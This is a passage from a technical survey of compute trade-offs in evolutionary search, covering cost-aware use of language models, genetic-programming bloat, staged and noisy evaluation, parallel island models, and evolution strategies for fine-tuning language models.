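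Random mutation still has the large advantage of needing almost no compute. AutoML-Zero's candidates took so little time to score that waiting for a language model to write each one would have slowed the search enormously.

### Cheap and expensive models

Georgiev and colleagues compared a powerful language model with a much smaller one that cost about 15 times less per input token and 30 times less per output token. They ran 50 experiments with the cheaper model and 20 with the more expensive one on an inequality problem with a fast evaluator. The cheaper model needed about twice as many calls, but running it many times was the least expensive way to beat the best published result, at a total cost of a few dollars.

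The extra calls also mean extra candidates to score. Let p be the price of a call to the expensive model and s the cost of scoring one candidate, and suppose that the cheap model costs a twentieth as much and needs twice as many calls. It is the better buy when

2 × (p/20 + s) < p + s, or s < 0.9p

For the 26 circles, scoring costs a fraction of a cent, so the cheap model could easily be the better buy. If scoring means training a neural network for an hour, the expensive model is probably the better buy. The threshold also falls as problems get harder, because the cheap model tends to need more calls relative to the expensive one. If it needs four times as many, it is the better buy only if s is below about 0.27p. On some problems, the cheap model may fail no matter how many calls are made. In the work on Nikodym sets, it never found the most elaborate constructions.

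Mixing stronger and cheaper models can work better than using either alone. Georgiev and colleagues found that some runs using only top models did worse than runs that occasionally used cheaper ones. They suggest that weaker models' proposals are worse on average but add variety. In Gideoni and colleagues' study, however, ShinkaEvolve's occasional use of cheaper models did not seem to make it much more cost-effective than simple methods that used only the strongest of its models. Mixing models is easy to try, but the evidence doesn't show that it reliably helps.

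### Bloat and buried changes

In genetic programming, if the search space sets no limit on size, programs also keep growing long after the growth has stopped being useful, which researchers call bloat. Langdon and Banzhaf (2019), in *Faster Genetic Programming GPquick via multicore and Advanced Vector Extensions*, let populations evolve for up to a million generations towards the formula x⁶ − 2x⁴ + x², which a program tree can express in 15 nodes as (x·x·x − x)·(x·x·x − x). In all ten runs with 4,000 programs, the largest tree reached a limit of 15 million nodes within 10,000 generations. In longer runs with 48 programs, some trees grew to almost 400 million nodes, and seven of the eleven runs ended when the computer ran out of memory.

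One explanation is that useless code protects useful code from crossover, which cuts a tree at a random place. A large tree full of ineffective branches is more likely to pass on its working part intact. In the runs with 4,000 programs, scores kept improving, typically through more than a thousand ever smaller gains, but the programs grew to a million times the necessary size.

Large programs also tend to be deep, and a change deep in a program often doesn't affect the output, so the evaluator can't detect it. Langdon (2022), in *Failed Disruption Propagation in Integer Genetic Programming*, took ten large programs evolved to produce the Fibonacci sequence. He injected errors at every point of every program on each of 20 tests, 9.7 million errors in all. In 99.7% of cases the program's output did not change. Adding 1 to the value at that point had nearly the same result as replacing it with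 a random 32-bit number. The chance that an error had any effect fell exponentially with depth, dropping a hundredfold over 14 to 23 nested operations.

This happens because most operations lose information. Both 3 + 5 and 2 + 6 give 8, so operations further up the tree receive the same input either way. Multiplying by zero gives zero whatever the other number is. *Long-Term Evolution of Genetic Programming Populations* (2017) describes the extreme case, in which a whole branch of an evolved tree always returns the same value, so no change below that point can affect the result.

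A mutation that doesn't change a program's output doesn't change its score either. Selection can't act on such mutations, so evolution in the deep parts of a program becomes a random walk. More tests help only slightly. Langdon (2022), *A Trillion Genetic Programming Instructions per Second*, estimates that the power of a test set grows with the logarithm of its size if the tests are independent and equally good, so going from a thousand tests to a million would only double the test set's power.

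Ordinary software shows a similar effect. *Deep Mutations have Little Impact* reports that in an image-processing program written in C, almost all changes more than 30 function calls deep had no external effect. Programs of a few hundred lines, such as those that language models edit, are probably much shallower, so the problem may matter less for them.

For searches that must produce something large, Langdon recommends many shallow modules instead of one deep program. The Fibonacci experiment suggests that a good test can catch most errors if it is within five to seven levels of them, and programmers already rely on this when they test each part of a program separately. One of his illustrations shows 1,300 small programs side by side, separated by gaps through which each can exchange data with its surroundings. He does not present a run that evolved such a system.

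## Making each evaluation cheaper without misranking candidates

Many candidates in an evolutionary search crash or score poorly, and a short test is often enough to show it. Replacing the full test with a shorter one lets the search evaluate more candidates with the same compute, but it may then discard a good candidate or promote a poor one.

### Staged tests

AlphaEvolve discards weak candidates early through a series of increasingly difficult tests, known as an evaluation cascade. Google Cloud's *Evaluator implementation patterns* recommends that users set up three tiers: checks that the code can run safely, checks that its answers are correct, and measurements of performance. According to Google Cloud's *Logical architecture of an evaluation harness for AlphaEvolve*, a program that fails the safety checks skips the compute-intensive tiers. Google Cloud advises giving partial credit for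 correctness, such as a score of 0.8 for passing four of five tests.

Suppose a search makes 1,000 candidates, of which 20 are good. A full test takes 20 GPU-hours (hours on one graphics processor) and a quick test takes one. The quick test passes 16 of the 20 good candidates and 98 of the 980 others.

| | Full test for everyone | Quick test first |
|---|---|---|
| Quick tests | 0 | 1,000 |
| Full tests | 1,000 | 114 |
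| Total GPU-hours | 20,000 | 3,280 |
| Good candidates found | 20 | 16 |
| GPU-hours per good candidate | 1,000 | 205 |

The quick test loses four good candidates but saves more than 16,000 GPU-hours. Spending the savings on more candidates of the same quality would bring the total to about 6,100 candidates and 98 good ones, if writing them costs little. In general, the quick test lowers the cost per good candidate if

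(cost of quick test ÷ cost of full test) + share of all candidates that pass < share of good candidates that pass

Here the left side is 0.05 + 0.114 = 0.164 and the right side is 0.8. If the quick test were no better than a coin toss, the left side would be 0.55 and the right side 0.5, so the search would do better without it. *Scaling Science* (2026) cites research in which unreliable quick tests increased the total compute a search used.

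The four lost candidates matter more if they have something in common. A network that learns slowly but ends up better may fail a short test every time, and making more candidates of that kind won't help. Discarding a candidate also rules out any descendants it might have had.

### Shorter training

When scoring a candidate requires training a model, the obvious way to save compute is to train for less time. *RLDiscover* (Li, Ge and colleagues, 2026) did this while evolving reinforcement-learning algorithms, which train a program by trial and error. Every candidate got one training run of 50,000 steps. The more promising ones got two runs of 200,000 steps, and the best five got three runs of a million steps. For 230 candidates, this took about 87 GPU-hours, compared with an estimated 1,330 to train them all fully.

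A score after 50,000 training steps is not comparable with one after 200,000, so Li and colleagues compared each new candidate's score after short training with the current leader's score at the same stage. The best candidate of each round also advanced while places remained, even if it did not beat the leader.

Even full training is an unreliable way to rank candidates if each is trained only once. On a simulated robot arm pick-and-place task, one evolved program scored 2.9, 2,887.3 and 3.9 in three training runs that differed only in their random seed. Its average score was 141 times the starting program's, but all of the improvement came from the second run.

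### Predicted scores

A search can also train a model to predict fitness and run the real test only on candidates with high predicted fitness. This is most useful when the real test is slow. *Janus* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a computer-network simulation that takes 11 to 27 hours.

A model trained to predict candidates' scores is accurate only near its training examples, and the search soon moves away from them. Liu and colleagues trained a predictor on variants close to a natural fluorescent protein and used it to guide a search over more distant ones. The search found variants whose fluorescence the predictor overestimated, so the predicted score rose to about 5.6 while the measured fluorescence fell to about 2.9.

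Their remedy is to keep updating the predictors. A language model writes each predictor as a short program, and results from real tests determine its parameters and whether it is kept. The rule for selecting predictors gives most weight to whether a predictor can identify the best candidates, because its average error over all candidates matters much less. The predictions determine only which candidates get a real test first, and no candidate can become a parent or the leader without a real test.

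On five engineering design tasks, this method achieved an average of 99% of the improvement of an ordinary search with 59% fewer real evaluations. That count doesn't include the cost of writing and fitting the predictors, so the method makes little sense for a problem like circle packing, where a real evaluation costs a fraction of a cent.

### Population Evolution

Training on less data is another way to reduce the compute needed to score candidates, but a design that works on a little data may not work on a lot. The search for the Lion optimizer had a similar problem. *Discovered, Not Designed* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents Population Evolution, a method from Meta that repeatedly checks whether results on small training sets hold on larger ones. In the paper's main example, LLM-driven evolution changes the architecture and training code of a small language model with about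 185 million parameters. The full training set has 97 billion tokens (words or parts of words), and the score is average accuracy on seven standard tests.

1. Five searches run in parallel on small subsets of the data. Two use 2% of it and three use 5%. A change qualifies for wider testing if it improves accuracy by at least 2% relative to the unmodified model on the same subset.
2. The system replays the change on the other four subsets, by applying it to the unmodified code and training again. The change must bring a gain of at least 1% on two of them.
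3. The system trains the changed model on two intermediate sets, each with about 10% of the data. One of these sets contains nothing that the five searches used. The change must bring a gain of at least 2% on both.
4. The system trains the changed model on all the data. A gain of at least 1% counts as a success.

Later prompts contain results from the replays and intermediate tests, including failures. They omit full-training results because a few early successes might pull all five searches towards similar designs.

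Peng and colleagues compared this method with five direct searches that trained every candidate on all the data. Both methods had the same total GPU compute.

| | Direct search | Population Evolution |
|---|---|---|
| Iterations per search | 14 | 100 |
| Full trainings attempted | 70 | 39 |
| Successful candidates | 0 | 13 |
| Best relative gain in accuracy | 0.92% | 2.48% |

The small subsets made the longer searches practical. 100 iterations of all five searches took about as many training steps as 19 full trainings. The results were similar for a model that handles images and text, with Population Evolution producing 57 successes from 61 full trainings, compared with 12 from 100 for direct search.

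Population Evolution's language-model advantage over direct search is smaller than the count of 13 successes to none suggests. The largest gain raised accuracy only from 40.25% to 41.25%, and the count depends on the threshold for success. With a threshold of 0.5%, direct search would have had six successes and Population Evolution 21. Peng and colleagues also report only one complete run of each method. The two methods differ both in Population Evolution's low-compute tests and in the information its searches share, so the comparison can't show how much each difference contributed.

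The low-compute tests often mispredicted full-scale results. Of the 39 candidates that passed them all, 26 did not succeed at full scale, including five whose training returned no score. One design gained 3.30% on its own subset but only 0.90% on the full data. The design with the best final result scored 1.17% worse than its parent on the subset where it evolved, so a rule that kept only improvements over the parent would have discarded it. The number of good designs the tests rejected is unknown, because rejected candidates never received full training.

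Population Evolution was less successful when it evolved a reinforcement-learning method for training models to write code. The small-scale tests used a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 408 programming problems. The best design improved the score by 32%, from about 11 problems solved to 15. The researchers then used each design that did well to train a model twice as large and scored that model on 423 other problems, where the best gain was 6.6%.

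Peng and colleagues then tested the two designs that had passed this test, and the best design from each of five searches that shared no information, on 632 new problems. All seven did worse than the unmodified reference, which solved 23.26% of the problems. The best evolved design solved 23.10%, one problem fewer. That difference is too small to show that the design was harmful, but the earlier gains had disappeared. Model size and training length had not changed since the previous test, which suggests that those gains were partly luck.

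### Choosing by noisy scores

A candidate's measured score is its true quality plus some error. Picking the highest score favours both good candidates and those whose errors raised their scores, so the winner's score usually overstates its quality.

Suppose 50 candidates would each answer 60% of questions correctly in the long run, and each takes a 100-question test. Their scores will typically miss the true value by about 5 percentage points. The highest score will average about 71%, although the top scorer is no better than the rest. With 500 candidates, the highest score will average about 75%. A larger search therefore overstates the top scorer's ability more, unless the tests also become more precise. With 1,000 questions per candidate, the highest of 50 scores would average between 63% and 64%.

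Gideoni and colleagues found this problem in searches for agent scaffolds. An agent scaffold is a program that organises a series of calls to a language model, for example by asking for several solutions and then a critique of each. The scaffolds answered questions from the AIME, an American mathematics competition with 30 questions a year, and could call a small model, GPT-4.1 nano, up to ten times per question. Scoring one scaffold in this kind of search typically costs $1 to $10, so researchers tend to use few questions. Here each scaffold answered the 2024 questions three times, giving 90 answers.

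The study compared ShinkaEvolve, an older system called ADAS, and independent sampling. Each method used the 2024 questions for validation, to choose its best scaffold, and was then tested on the 2025 questions. Accuracy fell by more than 10% between validation and test for all three methods. It fell by only about 5% for majority vote, a hand-written scaffold that asks the model the same question five or ten times and returns the most common answer. All three methods also scored below majority vote on the test.

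The 2025 questions were probably harder, which would explain why majority vote fell too. Selection can explain much of the rest. Gideoni and colleagues estimate that it would take about 60 repetitions of each question to reduce the typical error to half a percentage point. With three repetitions, the error would be about 2.2 points, and the highest-scoring of 50 equally good scaffolds would look about 5 points better than it was.

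Rescoring the chosen scaffolds with ten repetitions gave lower validation accuracy for every search method. Independent sampling had looked like the best of the three methods, but its advantage over ShinkaEvolve disappeared. If each scaffold were evaluated only once, ShinkaEvolve's would beat independent sampling's 49% of the time.

### Testing the leaders again

Gideoni and colleagues recommend a cascade that gives every scaffold the small test and only the top 20% a larger one. With 50 scaffolds, testing each on 90 answers and the top ten on another 300 requires 7,500 answers, half as many as giving all 50 the larger test. The second test should be independent of the first, since reusing answers that raised a score by luck would preserve part of the error. For final results, Gideoni and colleagues suggest at least 300 answers and a confidence interval.

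They also propose choosing the scaffold with the highest "probability of dominance", the chance that one evaluation of it would beat one evaluation of each of its rivals. For example, if one scaffold always scores 20% and another scores 12% nine times out of ten and 100% otherwise, the second has the higher average, 20.8%, but the first wins 90% of comparisons. The better choice depends on the use, and someone who plans to run the scaffold thousands of times may reasonably care more about the average.

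With both changes, independent sampling chose a scaffold that beat all the earlier evolved ones on the test. Better evaluation therefore kept the search from making a bad choice, but the chosen scaffold performed only about as well as a very simple program, majority vote with ten answers.

*Where Should the Evaluation Budget Go in LLM-Driven Agent Scaffold Evolution?* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested several ways of saving evaluations in ShinkaEvolve and a similar system, AdaEvolve, on four benchmarks with three runs per setting. Each run made 80 candidates and had 300 questions available for scoring them. The table gives the average score on separate test questions, with the amount of evaluation in brackets as a share of answering all 300 questions for every candidate.

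| Evaluation method | ShinkaEvolve | AdaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| No evaluation; keep the last working candidate | 50.4% (0%) | 59.1% (0%) |
| Random half of the questions | 69.1% (42%) | 68.9% (49%) |
| Cascade: 20% of the questions, then all for the leaders | 69.5% (47%) | 70.1% (56%) |
| All questions | 69.7% (84%) | 70.9% (99%) |
| Shared questions, then a final selection | 70.8% (44%) | 72.3% (46%) |

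Removing all evaluation hurt performance badly, but roughly halving it lowered scores by at most two points. The ranking of the four methods that used evaluation is less certain, because results on some benchmarks varied widely between runs.

The method in the last row, which Luo and colleagues designed, gives most candidates 60 questions, 54 of them the same for everyone. Sharing questions makes comparisons more precise because a hard question then lowers both scores. If two candidates a and b answer the same k questions, the variance of the difference between their scores is

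(σₐ² + σ_b² − 2 × covariance of their answers) / k

When two candidates answer separate questions, the covariance term in the variance of their score difference disappears. If each candidate is right 70% of the time and their answers have a correlation of 0.8, 60 shared questions measure the difference as precisely as 300 separate questions for each candidate.

The measured benefit was smaller. Luo and colleagues looked at pairs of candidates whose scores on all 300 questions differed by no more than three points. Scoring the two candidates on separate random questions ranked 63% of these pairs correctly, and scoring both on the same random questions ranked 65% correctly. Accuracy rose to 73% when the shared questions were ones that some earlier candidates had answered correctly and others had not.

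After the search, the method narrows down the candidates in a knockout. All candidates answer 30 questions, and the best 30 candidates continue. The best 15 remain after 60 questions and the best 8 after 120, and the method then picks the one with the best score on all 300. Answers from the search count towards these totals, which reduces the number of new answers needed. Without the knockout, the average test score with ShinkaEvolve fell by 1.7 points.

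Counting answers somewhat overstates the saving. With ShinkaEvolve, the method needed 52% as many answers as full evaluation but 65% as many tokens, partly because better candidates and more informative questions tended to need longer answers.

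## Evaluating many candidates at the same time

Tests that use less compute reduce the total work in a search, while running tests in parallel finishes the same work sooner. Each candidate in a round can be scored independently, so in principle 100 machines can score 100 candidates at once. In practice the speed-up is usually smaller, because some candidates take longer to score than others and each round builds on the one before.

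### Three ways to share the work

The simplest arrangement has one coordinator and many workers.

1. The coordinator makes a round of candidates and sends one to each worker.
2. Each worker runs the evaluator and returns a score.
3. When the last score arrives, the coordinator selects parents and makes the next round.

Waiting for the last score can leave most of the hardware idle. Suppose that 95 of 100 workers finish in one minute and the other five take ten. The round lasts ten minutes, so 1,000 worker-minutes are available, but the workers use only 95 × 1 + 5 × 10 = 145 of them, or 14.5%.

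A time limit is the easiest remedy. In *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017) trained networks to control simulated robots in trials of varying length. They capped the length and adjusted the cap during training. A cap at twice the average length keeps the processors busy at least half the time. In the example above, a cap of about 2.1 minutes would achieve this by cutting off the five slow candidates. Stopping a trial early may do little harm if the unfinished trial still gives a usable score, but a circle-packing program that runs out of time scores zero.

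Asynchronous replacement removes the wait altogether.

1. The coordinator gives every worker a candidate.
2. As soon as any worker finishes, the coordinator adds the scored candidate to the population and removes a weak or old member.
3. The coordinator picks a parent from the population as it stands, makes a new candidate and gives it to the free worker.

With the same mix of fast and slow candidates, 100 workers would complete about 690 candidates instead of 100 in ten minutes. The 2017 search for image classifiers worked this way on 250 computers. One drawback is that a new candidate can't build on evaluations still in progress. Another is a bias towards designs that are quick to score. While a ten-minute candidate is being scored, a one-minute candidate can produce nine or ten generations of descendants, even if the fitness function doesn't reward speed.

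The third arrangement uses islands.

1. Each machine, or group of machines, runs its own search on its own population.
2. At intervals, each island sends copies of some members to other islands.
3. The arrivals replace existing members, and the islands carry on separately.

Islands exchange little data, and they do not have to wait for each other if each accepts migrants whenever they arrive. They are also easy to combine with the other arrangements, since each island can have its own coordinator and workers.

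### How islands can beat a proportional speed-up

Koza and Andre (1995) tested different migration rates on the even-5-parity problem, which asks for a program that detects whether an even number of its five inputs are true. The search needed the least computation at a migration rate of 8%, at which an island of 500 programs would send out 40 at a time. At this rate, the search also needed less computation than a single mixed population of the same total size on one computer. The parallel hardware already sped up a fixed amount of computation nearly in proportion to the number of processors, so the reduction in computation made the overall speed-up more than proportional.

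An invented example shows how 64 machines can find a solution more than 64 times as fast as one. Suppose that they do a fixed amount of computing 60 times as fast as one machine, and that dividing the population into 64 islands halves the number of candidates needed. They then find the solution 120 times as fast. The extra factor of two comes from a better search method, which one machine could also use by simulating the 64 islands in turn. The 64 machines would be only 60 times as fast as that machine.

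The usual explanation for the saving is that islands preserve diversity. They keep different partial solutions, which crossover can combine once migration brings them together. Too little migration keeps these solutions apart, while too much makes the islands behave like one population. This explanation fits the CodeEvolve experiment, in which the ring of islands did best. But the 8% figure comes from a single small problem and may not suit others.

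### The limit set by sequence

Some evaluations cannot run in parallel because each one starts from the result of the last. If a design needs 200 successive improvements and each requires a ten-minute evaluation, the search takes more than 33 hours, no matter how many machines are available. Extra machines can only increase the chance that a given round finds an improvement, or the size of that improvement.

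Suppose that each candidate independently has a probability p of improving on its parent, and that each round has λ candidates. The expected number of rounds until an improvement is

1 / (1 − (1 − p)^λ)

For p = 1%, this gives:

| Candidates per round | Expected rounds | Expected evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 10.5 | 105 |
| 100 | 1.6 | 158 |
| 1,000 | 1.0 | 1,000 |

The first tenfold increase in workers makes the search almost ten times as fast with almost no extra evaluations. The last tenfold increase cuts the time by about a third but requires six times as many evaluations. Adding workers starts to help less when λ gets close to 1/p, the average number of candidates needed to find an improvement when they are evaluated one at a time.

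Theorists have proved similar limits for whole searches, using a very simple algorithm. It keeps one string of n bits. Each round makes λ copies of the string, flipping each bit with probability 1/n, and the best copy replaces the parent unless it is worse. De Jong, Jansen and Wegener (2004), in *On the Choice of Offspring Population Size in Evolutionary Algorithms*, studied this algorithm on test problems including OneMax, where the score is the number of ones, and LeadingOnes, where it is the number of ones before the first zero. Doerr and Künnemann (2015) extended the analysis to all linear functions, in which each bit has its own weight and the score is the total weight of the ones. *The (1+λ) Evolutionary Algorithm with Self-Adjusting Mutation Rate* (2017) collects the results. Up to constant factors, the expected number of rounds is

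- n + (n log n)/λ for the hardest linear functions;
- n + n²/λ for LeadingOnes.

In each formula, only the second term shrinks as λ grows. The speed-up is therefore roughly proportional to λ until the two terms are equal, at about λ = log n for the hardest linear functions and λ = n for LeadingOnes. For OneMax, the limit is slightly higher than log n, at about log n × log log n / log log log n. The table shows the two formulas for n = 1,000, with every hidden constant set to 1 for illustration.

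| λ | Rounds, linear function | Evaluations, linear function | Rounds, LeadingOnes | Evaluations, LeadingOnes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7,908 | 7,908 | 1,001,000 | 1,001,000 |
| 7 | 1,987 | 13,908 | 143,857 | 1,007,000 |
| 50 | 1,138 | 56,908 | 21,000 | 1,050,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,007 | 1,006,908 | 2,000 | 2,000,000 |

LeadingOnes benefits from many more workers than a linear function does, because improvements are rare throughout the search. A copy improves only if it flips the first 0 and keeps every 1 before it, which happens with probability at most 1/n. On a linear function, a random starting string has hundreds of bits worth flipping, so early rounds with many candidates produce more improvements than the search can use.

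These formulas assume a single parent, no crossover, error-free scores, evaluations of equal length and instant communication. They show how the returns diminish, but a designer can't use them to decide how many machines to rent. A large round can also help because its best candidate may be much better than an average one. *A Tight Runtime Analysis of the (1+(λ,λ)) Genetic Algorithm on OneMax* (2015) finds that this happens often in a related algorithm with crossover.

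*Towards a Theory-Guided Benchmarking Suite for Discrete Black-Box Optimization Heuristics* (2018) points out that making candidates one at a time should be best if only the number of evaluations matters, because each candidate can then build on every earlier success. A compromise is to vary the number of candidates per round. One scheme in *Theory of Parameter Control for Discrete Black-Box Optimization* (2018) starts with a single candidate, doubles the number after every round without an improvement, and goes back to one after a success. On OneMax, it needs at most on the order of n rounds, and its total number of evaluations is still on the order of n log n, as in a search that makes one candidate at a time. The scheme would suit machines rented by the minute better than a cluster that costs the same when it is idle.

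### AlphaEvolve with 2 to 20 threads

LLM-driven evolution involves the same trade-off. With more threads, AlphaEvolve got results faster but at a higher total cost. Each thread made its own calls to the language model, and the threads shared their best constructions. Georgiev and colleagues tested 2, 5, 10 and 20 threads, averaging over 100, 40, 20 and 10 experiments respectively, and describe the results as noisy.

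Doubling the threads roughly doubles the rate of model calls, so the total cost rises unless the search also finishes in half the time. For example, if 20 threads finished five times as fast as two, they would make twice as many calls in total. The evaluators would also use twice as much processor time, because each program runs for a fixed time. The search probably loses efficiency because, when one of 20 threads starts a new program, up to 19 others are still in progress and the prompt can't include their results. Georgiev and colleagues recommend many threads for rapid exploration, and fewer threads over a longer period to save money.

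### Genetic programming on graphics processors

A graphics processor (GPU) is fast when it can apply the same operation to thousands of numbers at once. Genetic programming fits this badly, since every program in the population has a different shape. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Population-Level Parallelism in Tree-Based Genetic Programming for GPU Acceleration*, present a system called EvoGP that stores each program tree as lists of equal length. The lists record what is at each point of the tree and how large the branch starting there is. One of the parents in Koza and Poli's worked example looks like this:

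```
Program:       x·x + 1
Contents:      +  *  x  x  1
Branch size:   5  3  1  1  1
```

To replace the first x with the branch x + 1, the GPU copies the entries before that x, inserts three new ones and copies the rest. It then adds 2 to the size of each branch that contains the change:

```
Program:       (x + 1)·x + 1
Contents:      +  *  +  x  1  x  1
Branch size:   7  5  3  1  1  1  1
```

EvoGP pads all the lists to the same length, 512 entries in the experiments, so the GPU can perform crossover and mutation on the whole population at once. It also scores many programs at once when the dataset is small. When there are more rows of data than processor cores, a single program keeps the GPU busy, so EvoGP scores the programs one after another.

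Wu and colleagues measure speed in program nodes evaluated per second. The figures below, in billions, are for their smallest and largest regression datasets.

| Population | 60 rows of data | 1,503 rows of data |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.6 | 12 |
| 1,000 | 4.2 | 51 |
| 10,000 | 13 | 83 |
| 100,000 | 37 | 92 |
| 1,000,000 | 40 | 87 |

At first, additional programs mostly run on idle cores, so a larger population takes little extra time. Once the GPU is full, ten times as many programs take about ten times as long. The GPU fills up at around 100,000 programs for the small dataset and between 5,000 and 10,000 for the large one.

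With a million programs, EvoGP is up to 528 times as fast as SRGPU, an earlier GPU library, and up to 18 times as fast as Operon, the fastest CPU library in the comparison. On larger datasets, these advantages fall to 36 times and nearly eight times, respectively. The comparison with Operon is more useful to someone choosing hardware, because SRGPU handles programs one after another and leaves much of the GPU idle.

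Wu and colleagues also gave populations of three sizes the same running time on 12 tasks. The largest population finished with the best result on every one. Four of the tasks show the range:

| Task and measure | 200 programs | 1,000 programs | 5,000 programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting daily demand (error, lower is better) | 374.6 | 21.3 | 2.0 |
| Classifying wines (accuracy) | 82.3% | 95.1% | 97.4% |
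| HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot (reward) | 5,781 | 11,954 | 13,863 |
| Swimmer, a simulated swimming robot (reward) | 365 | 371 | 372 |

The larger populations could score many more candidates in the same time, so this result supports filling the GPU, not using large populations in general. The daily-demand dataset has only 60 rows, so part of the improvement there may be overfitting.

### Evolution strategies

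In the methods above, most scores serve only to decide which candidates become parents. Evolution strategies use every score in the round to calculate one shared change. Let θ be the current list of numbers, such as the weights of a network. Each of n workers adds its own random noise εᵢ, scaled by a factor σ, and obtains the score Fᵢ of the altered list θ + σεᵢ. The update is

θ ← θ + α × (1/(nσ)) × (F₁ε₁ + F₂ε₂ + … + Fₙεₙ)

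where α sets the size of the step. Noise that led to a high score gets a large weight in the sum, so θ moves towards it.

Take a single number, θ = 1, with the fitness function F(θ) = −(θ − 3)², which is highest at 3. Let σ = 0.1 and use a mirrored pair of noise values, +1 and −1. The scores are F(1.1) = −3.61 and F(0.9) = −4.41. The weighted sum is −3.61 + 4.41 = 0.80, and dividing by nσ = 0.2 gives 4. This is exactly the slope of F at θ = 1, calculated from two scores without differentiating F. With α = 0.1, θ moves from 1 to 1.4.

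In general, the formula estimates the slope of a blurred version of the fitness function, in which the value at each point is the average score of nearby points chosen by adding random noise. The blurred version is smooth even if the original has jumps, so the method works with scores such as "solved" or "not solved". Backpropagation, the method ordinarily used to train networks, needs a smooth function because it works backwards through the network to calculate how each weight affected the result.

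Adding workers makes the estimate more accurate, since the variance of its error falls in proportion to 1/n. But if workers had to send their noise to one another, each would have to send a million numbers per round for a network with a million weights. Salimans and colleagues avoided this with shared random seeds. A seed is a number that makes a random-number generator produce the same sequence every time.

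1. Every worker starts with the same weights and the same list of seeds, one for each worker.
2. Each worker generates noise from its own seed, adds it to the weights and runs a trial.
3. Each worker sends its score, a single number, to all the others.
4. Each worker regenerates everyone's noise from the seeds and calculates the same update.

All copies of the network therefore stay identical, although no worker ever sends weights. The fourth step takes longer as the number of workers grows, but it was still a small part of the total time with 1,440 workers.

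The researchers, then at OpenAI, tested this in 2017 on a simulated humanoid robot that had to learn to walk. Training took about 11 hours on one machine with 18 processor cores, and 10 minutes on 80 machines with 1,440 cores in total. With 80 times the hardware, training was about 66 times as fast and used roughly 240 core-hours instead of 200. They also trained networks to play 51 Atari video games, taking about an hour per game on 720 processors. These networks did better than those trained with A3C, a leading reinforcement-learning method at the time, on 23 games and worse on 28.

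Evolution strategies needed between three and ten times as much game experience as A3C to match its final performance on most games. Without backpropagation, each trial needed only about a third as much computation, which partly offset the need for more experience. Evolution strategies were therefore a good choice when simulated trials took little computation and many processors were available to run them.

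### Fine-tuning language models

The networks of 2017 were tiny by later standards. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) showed that adding noise to billions of weights can work for fine-tuning, the further training of a finished language model on a particular task. Researchers had generally assumed that this would be hopeless. The team used only 30 candidates per round and changed every weight in the model. To save memory, their program adds the noise to the model one layer at a time, scores the result, regenerates the same noise from its seed and subtracts it.

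Their main test was Countdown, in which a model has to combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, it can make 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3 by computing 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. They compared evolution strategies with two standard reinforcement-learning methods, PPO and GRPO. GRPO samples several answers to each question and uses backpropagation to make the better ones more likely. The table shows four of the seven models.

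| Model | Before fine-tuning | Best reinforcement-learning result | Evolution strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5, 0.5 billion weights | 0.1% | 0.5% | 14.4% |
| Qwen-2.5, 3 billion | 10.0% | 32.5% | 60.5% |
| Qwen-2.5, 7 billion | 31.2% | 55.1% | 66.8% |
| Llama-3.1, 8 billion | 8.1% | 51.3% | 61.2% |

Evolution strategies beat reinforcement learning on all seven models with the same settings throughout, even though the researchers tuned the reinforcement-learning settings for each model. Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026) later found a much smaller difference in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, where they fine-tuned a newer Qwen model with four billion weights on the same task. Evolution strategies reached 75.1% after 100 rounds and 78.6% after 300, while GRPO reached 74.5%. The size of the advantage evidently depends on the model and on how researchers set up the reinforcement learning.

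#### EGGROLL

Large populations are awkward for language models because every candidate has different weights. A GPU normally loads a weight matrix once and uses it for many inputs, but with separate noise for each candidate it has to generate or load a new matrix every time. EGGROLL, which Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, introduced, makes the noise much simpler. For each weight matrix W, it draws one random column a and one random row b, and uses their product as the noise. A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has 16.8 million entries, but this noise takes only 8,192 random numbers. For an input x, the layer's output is

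(W + σab)x = Wx + σa(bx)

All candidates share the matrix W, and the second term adds only a little work for each one. EGGROLL runs at up to 91% of the speed of the unaltered model on the GPU, and for large models and populations it is over 100 times as fast as the ordinary method. The combined update adds up the noise of many candidates, so it can have a more complex form than the noise of any one candidate.

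Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, calculate that such simple noise makes the estimate of the slope only slightly worse. For a matrix 4,096 wide, the variance of the estimate is 0.098% higher than with ordinary noise, if the score changes roughly linearly over the range of the noise. They also prove that the average update can point away from the best solution on some strongly curved functions. But in their tests on small blocks of a real language model, the average update stayed closely aligned with the true slope.

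Sarkar and colleagues used EGGROLL to train a small language model from scratch with 1,048,576 candidates per round on a single GPU. The model's error on new text was 3.40 bits per byte, compared with 3.58 for a similar-sized model trained by backpropagation on batches of the same size. But EGGROLL used about 180 times as many GPU-hours, and the comparison model used a basic optimizer instead of a stronger one such as AdamW. On this evidence, extra compute can make up for limited data, but EGGROLL is a very compute-intensive way to train a model that backpropagation can handle.

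EGGROLL used compute more efficiently in fine-tuning. On Countdown, it raised a model with 1.5 billion weights to 35% accuracy, while GRPO reached 23% on the same hardware in the same time. The model was an RWKV, which needs little memory for each answer in progress, so many candidates fit on the GPU at once. EGGROLL ran 1,024 answers in parallel, compared with 64 for GRPO. On Qwen models, which need more memory per answer, the two methods performed about equally.

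#### More updates or better ones

The original EGGROLL scores each noise pattern twice, once added and once subtracted. Kaya and Hashemi score it once and subtract the average score of the other candidates instead. They used the freed compute in two ways, across 14 combinations of model and task.

First, they doubled the number of noise patterns without changing the number of evaluations. In a separate test, this roughly halved the squared error of each update, but it made no clear difference to the trained model in 13 of the 14 cases. Then they used the original number of patterns and trained for as long as the original method had taken. This brought a statistically significant improvement in 11 cases. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, a model with 14 billion weights improved from 44.7% to 52.8%, because it completed about 523 updates instead of 200 in 29 hours.

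In these experiments, making more updates therefore helped more than making each update more accurate. The comparison may understate the value of accuracy, because the researchers kept the step size fixed, and a more accurate update might have allowed a larger step.

#### Side effects of noisy updates

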